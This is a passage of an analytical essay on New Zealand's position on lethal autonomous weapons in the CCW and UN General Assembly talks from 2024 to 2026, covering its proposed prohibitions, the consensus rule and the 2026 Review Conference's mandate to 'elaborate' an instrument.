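The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), sent that May, is the government's longest statement of its position. The government still wanted binding prohibitions and regulation, and thought a blanket ban would be neither constructive nor widely supported. It wanted any definition to be flexible and "technology-neutral" to avoid accidentally excluding future weapons. In October 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called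 for treaty negotiations. New Zealand "takes note" of this call, which is diplomatic wording that stops short of outright endorsement.

One of two changes in 2024 was that New Zealand endorsed the non-binding US-led declaration on military AI, which the 2021 policy allowed as an interim step. New Zealand told the Secretary-General that such initiatives help to share good practice and build norms. The endorsement also suited a concern that the 2021 minute had not mentioned. According to RNZ, a January briefing told ministers that the country needed to preserve access to technology relevant to "interoperability with security partners".

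The ministry also stopped convening its working group of officials and outside experts. RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) reports that the ministry cited "resourcing constraints" but conceded that the group's only financial costs were small payments to the non-government members. The associate foreign minister, Todd McClay, cited slow international progress. Both denied any change of priorities, and the formal position supports them. But the group's purpose was to help develop policy on difficult legal and ethical questions, which New Zealand had not settled.

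### What a new prohibition would add

The main objection to the proposal in WP.4 is that prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with IHL seems to add nothing if, as its sponsors wrote, such weapons are "de facto already prohibited". Acheson reports that Russia told the GGE in July 2022 that IHL did not need adapting to these weapons, and that the United Kingdom considered existing IHL suitable for regulating them. Some supporters of a treaty made a related complaint about the 2023 report. The ICRC concluded in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) that the agreed prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", above all because it gives no guidance on which weapons are incapable of complying.

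New Zealand answered the objection in its 2024 submission. It accepted that IHL applies in full, but argued that these weapons make the law hard to apply and enforce. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, and recognising this takes judgement. To judge proportionality, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, which is difficult to reduce to instructions for a machine. If nobody can make that judgement, it is harder to work out which precautions are feasible. It is also unclear who would be legally accountable when an attack by an autonomous weapon breaks the law.

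States are supposed to identify unlawful weapons through weapons reviews, which New Zealand considered necessary but insufficient. States have no common standards for these reviews and no duty to share the results. It is also unclear how reliably a review can assess what an autonomous weapon will do on a given occasion.

The argument about reviews is the most convincing part of the answer. Each state now decides for itself whether a weapon is "already prohibited". Two states could examine the six-hour drone and reach opposite conclusions without disclosing them. A treaty that named the disqualifying features would give them the same test. The CCW's protocols already work this way. One bans blinding lasers by name, although the law of war had general rules against unnecessary suffering long before that ban.

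But this justifies a prohibition only if it adds something to existing law. In New Zealand's wording, the ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL repeats existing law, so only the added words about effects that nobody can anticipate or control could do that. To give those words force, states would have to agree on how much a commander must be able to foresee. The ICRC has been more specific, and would prohibit weapons that learn new targets during use. A treaty would also need common review standards or a duty to share review results, because otherwise each state would apply the new test privately, as it does the existing ones.

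Accountability is a better argument for regulation than for a ban. If a well-tested drone that can comply with IHL mistook a bus for a tank once in ten thousand flights, a ban on weapons incapable of compliance would not cover the drone, but someone would still have to be accountable for the mistake. Rules on command, training and incident reporting, like those in Damico's draft, would help more than such a ban. The accountability gap mainly concerns individuals, since the GGE had agreed in 2022 that states remain responsible. New Zealand noted that the use of an autonomous weapon could be a war crime under existing law.

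Other parts of New Zealand's case concern matters that IHL does not govern. The government thought it "almost certain" that autonomous weapons would spread, including to armed groups, and feared that they would make governments more willing to use force. It also worried that police forces might use them, and that biased data could lead to human rights violations. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL would not address these concerns either.

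An ethical test would go beyond existing law, and New Zealand had public support for one. In its 2021 survey of 2,000 people, 72 per cent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, and one of their main concerns was that it would cross a moral line. Yet New Zealand's wording on ethics remained unsettled. In the submission it sought to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Read literally, this would not prohibit a weapon that failed only one of the tests, whereas Cabinet had written "legal or ethical". The "and" is probably loose drafting, because the next paragraph describes weapons as potentially beneficial only if they "meet ethical and legal requirements". New Zealand did not specify the ethical requirements, and it did not take up the ICRC's proposal to prohibit weapons that target people. It observed that, on how much human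 control is enough, the international community "appears some way from a definitive answer, despite the stakes".

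## New Zealand, the consensus rule and the Seventh Review Conference

New Zealand appears never to have criticised the consensus rule in its own name. It has criticised several things the rule makes possible, and it has signed joint texts that come closer to criticising the rule itself.

### New Zealand's own words

The statement of the 16 in December 2021 came nearest to challenging the consensus rule, but it criticised how some governments use the rule, not the rule itself. The paper of the 23, three months later, only warned that the CCW had to produce something substantive, which members could do without changing how they take decisions. Both are also joint texts, so they may be milder or stronger than New Zealand wanted.

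In the 2024 submission, which New Zealand made alone, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade calls the GGE "a useful forum" but also sees value in "a broader and more inclusive discussion" at the UN General Assembly. It gives membership as the reason, since every UN member sits in the Assembly, whereas most CCW parties are in what the ministry calls the "Global North". The Assembly also decides by vote, so one state cannot block a resolution there. The ministry does not make this point, though a government unhappy with consensus could have.

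The submission says that the practical access of international organisations and civil society to the CCW has recently deteriorated, and that this "needs to be halted and reversed". It argues that past restrictions on weapons often came only after outsiders had supplied new evidence and arguments.

In November 2024 Lucy Duncan, New Zealand's ambassador in Geneva, was warmer about the CCW. In *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*, a statement to that year's annual meeting, Duncan said the CCW had "continued value in setting international rules on specific weapons" and thanked the GGE's chair for trying to build consensus. Duncan also called it essential that members be able to discuss the protocol on incendiary weapons at these meetings. By September 2026 New Zealand was saying that such discussions "have been stymied in recent years", without saying who had stymied them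 or how.

Other governments were more direct. Sri Lanka told the preparatory meeting on 7 September 2026 that consensus is important but "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This was a mild statement, but it went further than New Zealand did. New Zealand may have seen little point in attacking a rule that it could not change without the agreement of the states that benefit from it.

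### Observers, agendas and a 31-minute meeting

Russia contributed a good deal to the deterioration in access. It kept the GGE from meeting formally for part of March 2022 and later contested non-governmental observers' right to speak. It told the September 2026 meeting that observers had made "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states in 2022 and 2023. Russia reads the rules of procedure as giving such groups no automatic right to speak in plenary. Members had argued about this at their annual meetings since 2023 without settling it, and Russia blamed European Union countries in particular for the failure of one compromise.

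Russia let the preparatory meeting go ahead on the condition that observers speak and submit papers only within their specialities and accuse no state. If they broke this condition, Russia would treat the decision confirming the rules as "null and void". It added that this set no precedent. The chair took note, asked whether anyone objected, and moved on.

The arrangement lasted for that meeting only. On 16 November, the first day of the Review Conference, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A state loses little by raising a procedural objection like this. The conference had five days, so each hour spent on the agenda did the most harm to the delegations that most wanted a result.

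The annual meeting of November 2025 avoided such a fight because it took up so little business. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, so New Zealand had no chance to repeat there what Duncan had said the year before.

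### Is the veto worth keeping?

Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a binding instrument because its members lack a common purpose, rely on consensus and have no deadlines, and because some of them threaten the inclusion of others. The consensus rule contributes to the last two problems, since a state that can veto a treaty can also veto a deadline or an observer's right to speak. Voting could impose a deadline on reluctant states, but it could not give them a common purpose.

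The main argument for the CCW is its membership. Singapore made the most careful version of this argument, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 8 September 2026. It said that many people consider a legally binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would not be. If the states best able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out, it said, the instrument would "hardly be considered effective". South Korea wanted all the major states in the process. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the subject to another forum could deepen divisions.

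These are good reasons to include the military powers in the talks, but weaker reasons to give each of them a veto, since Russia could join a consensus on a protocol and never ratify it. A government that has helped to write a text is probably more likely to accept it, but the others lose whatever they have to take out of the text to gain that chance.

New Zealand already supports treaties that several major powers have stayed out of. Its *United Nations General Assembly*, an October 2024 statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee, praised the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, among others, for reducing human suffering. These treaties are an imperfect precedent for one on autonomous weapons. A country can give up cluster munitions without worrying very much about whether its enemies do the same, but giving up autonomous weapons would be harder if an enemy's could react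 faster than any human crew. This objection is stronger against a total ban than against New Zealand's proposal, which would prohibit weapons that their users cannot control, because an armed force has little to gain from such weapons even if its enemy has them.

### New Zealand in the General Assembly

New Zealand could also work on the subject in the General Assembly, where Russia had one vote among many. In 2022 it was one of 70 states that backed a joint statement there on autonomous weapons. The next year it co-sponsored the Austrian-led resolution 78/241, which stressed the urgency of the problem and grouped the risks as humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical. New Zealand's 2024 submission uses the same five headings.

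In October 2024, three months after the ministry paused its advisory group, New Zealand described itself as a "main sponsor" of Austria's next resolution, which became 79/62. It said the subject deserved the attention of the full UN membership. The resolution set up open informal consultations, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists New Zealand among the speakers on 12 May 2025.

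Campaigners and New Zealand wanted different things from those consultations. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged governments to attend with the goal of adopting a treaty. Duncan called the consultations "complementary to the work of the GGE", a source of momentum and inclusivity. New Zealand held the same position the following autumn, when it was again a main sponsor of the resolution. New Zealand's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025) commends the resolution for highlighting the GGE's work and supporting its progress. Stop Killer Robots, which lists New Zealand among the co-sponsors, responded by urging states to start negotiations at once with whoever was willing.

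So New Zealand used the Assembly to put pressure on the CCW rather than to replace it. Cabinet's 2021 policy left the country free to join another forum, but the Assembly's resolutions created consultations, not negotiations.

### The rolling text and the paper of the 42

Meanwhile the GGE had, for the first time, begun working from a single draft that it revised from session to session. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced this "rolling text" at the second session of 2024. The text set out possible elements of an instrument, drawn from states' proposals and the group's earlier work. In den Bosch later said it had helped delegations move from political positioning to legal, military and technical detail.

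In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted the statement as a working paper on behalf of 42 CCW parties, including New Zealand. The paper is dated 26 November and missed the deadline for the annual meeting, which had been scheduled for 12 to 14 November.

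It claimed that the rolling text, though still "a work in progress", was already sufficient to fulfil the GGE's mandate, which asked only for a set of elements. It also claimed that those elements were a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", and that states could settle any remaining differences during negotiations. The second claim addressed a familiar argument for delay, that states must agree on everything before they negotiate. That requirement would let a government that does not want negotiations prevent them by continuing to disagree.

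The 42 states wanted to negotiate an instrument "within the CCW" but did not say that it should be legally binding, which probably helped to widen the group. France, Germany, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden all signed, so six of the seven states behind the cautious European proposal of 2022 were now ready to negotiate. The seventh was the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks. None of the ten sponsors of the US-led draft articles signed. On this question New Zealand differed from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

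WILPF, which runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that the number of states willing to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 76, including 70 CCW parties. Those 70 were a majority of the CCW's 128 parties.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

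The GGE adopted its report on the night of 4 September. In den Bosch dated the adoption to that Friday, while France and the United States recalled it as early Saturday morning. The report contains a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had been unable to agree on for years. It also affirms that IHL applies, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and sets out measures on risk reduction and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

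By then, much had been removed from the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version. Ireland also regretted the loss of references to ethical perspectives and to legal reviews of modified weapons.

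New Zealand's most serious loss was the prohibition on unpredictable weapons, which it had sought since 2021. The ICRC said the prohibition was dropped despite broad support throughout the mandate. New Zealand's delegate said only that the country "would have preferred a stronger outcome in several areas".

Delegations disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France said that the report confirmed it, and Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect it. Both may have been partly right. The ICRC saw a structure of prohibitions and restrictions in the group's work, but thought that the report mostly recalled general rules of IHL and gave little guidance to people who build or use the weapons. The 2023 report had drawn much the same criticism.

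The group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, and that it decide "by consensus" on what should follow. On 7 September New Zealand said it was high time to negotiate an "effective, binding regulatory framework". In the debate the next day it asked for "a clear mandate" to negotiate an instrument based on the two-tier approach. It said that it still favoured a legally binding instrument, and that renewing the old mandate to produce another version of the elements "would not be adequate". These are the clearest demands for negotiations that New Zealand made in the talks. The ICRC made the same argument, and its delegate described the mandate as finished.

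Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. India also wanted deliberations to continue. The United States neither asked for negotiations nor rejected them, but said the group would need several years, more sessions and perhaps technical subgroups, whatever the mandate's wording. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept less to reach agreement.

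Panama raised another possibility, using Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of members to have a conference convened on a proposed protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate in August, one more than a majority. Those parties might not all request such a conference, however, and members would still expect it to adopt the protocol by consensus. According to Panama, a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore mentioned this option. New Zealand welcomed that paper as a useful basis for discussion but did not comment on Article 8.

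### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had reported its highest count of supporters so far in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is not clear whether New Zealand is one of the 98, though its September statements would qualify it. No New Zealand statement from the conference has come to light, so the September statements are the best guide to what it wanted.

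The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, though the headline, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names both countries. States agreed instead that the GGE would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

In December 2021, the GGE's chair proposed a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". After five years, members had agreed to the word "instrument" but not to "negotiate".

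The new mandate requires the group to elaborate an instrument, so its members will have to write one and bargain over the wording, whatever they call the process. This goes beyond another round of work on elements, which New Zealand had specifically rejected, but it is not the mandate to negotiate that New Zealand had asked for.

The missing verb also left the legal form open. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), drafting will continue until 2028, and whether the result is legally binding depends on what the GGE recommends. Løvold expects further delaying tactics when a later CCW meeting considers adopting the result as a binding protocol. A state opposed to a treaty could therefore object to particular provisions, then to a recommendation that they be binding, and finally to the protocol.

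Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is milder. The mandate requires a text, so "empty" is too strong, but its wording does not oblige the GGE to restore what it dropped in September. If New Zealand still wants its prohibition on unpredictable weapons, it has until 2028 to persuade the governments that would not accept it.
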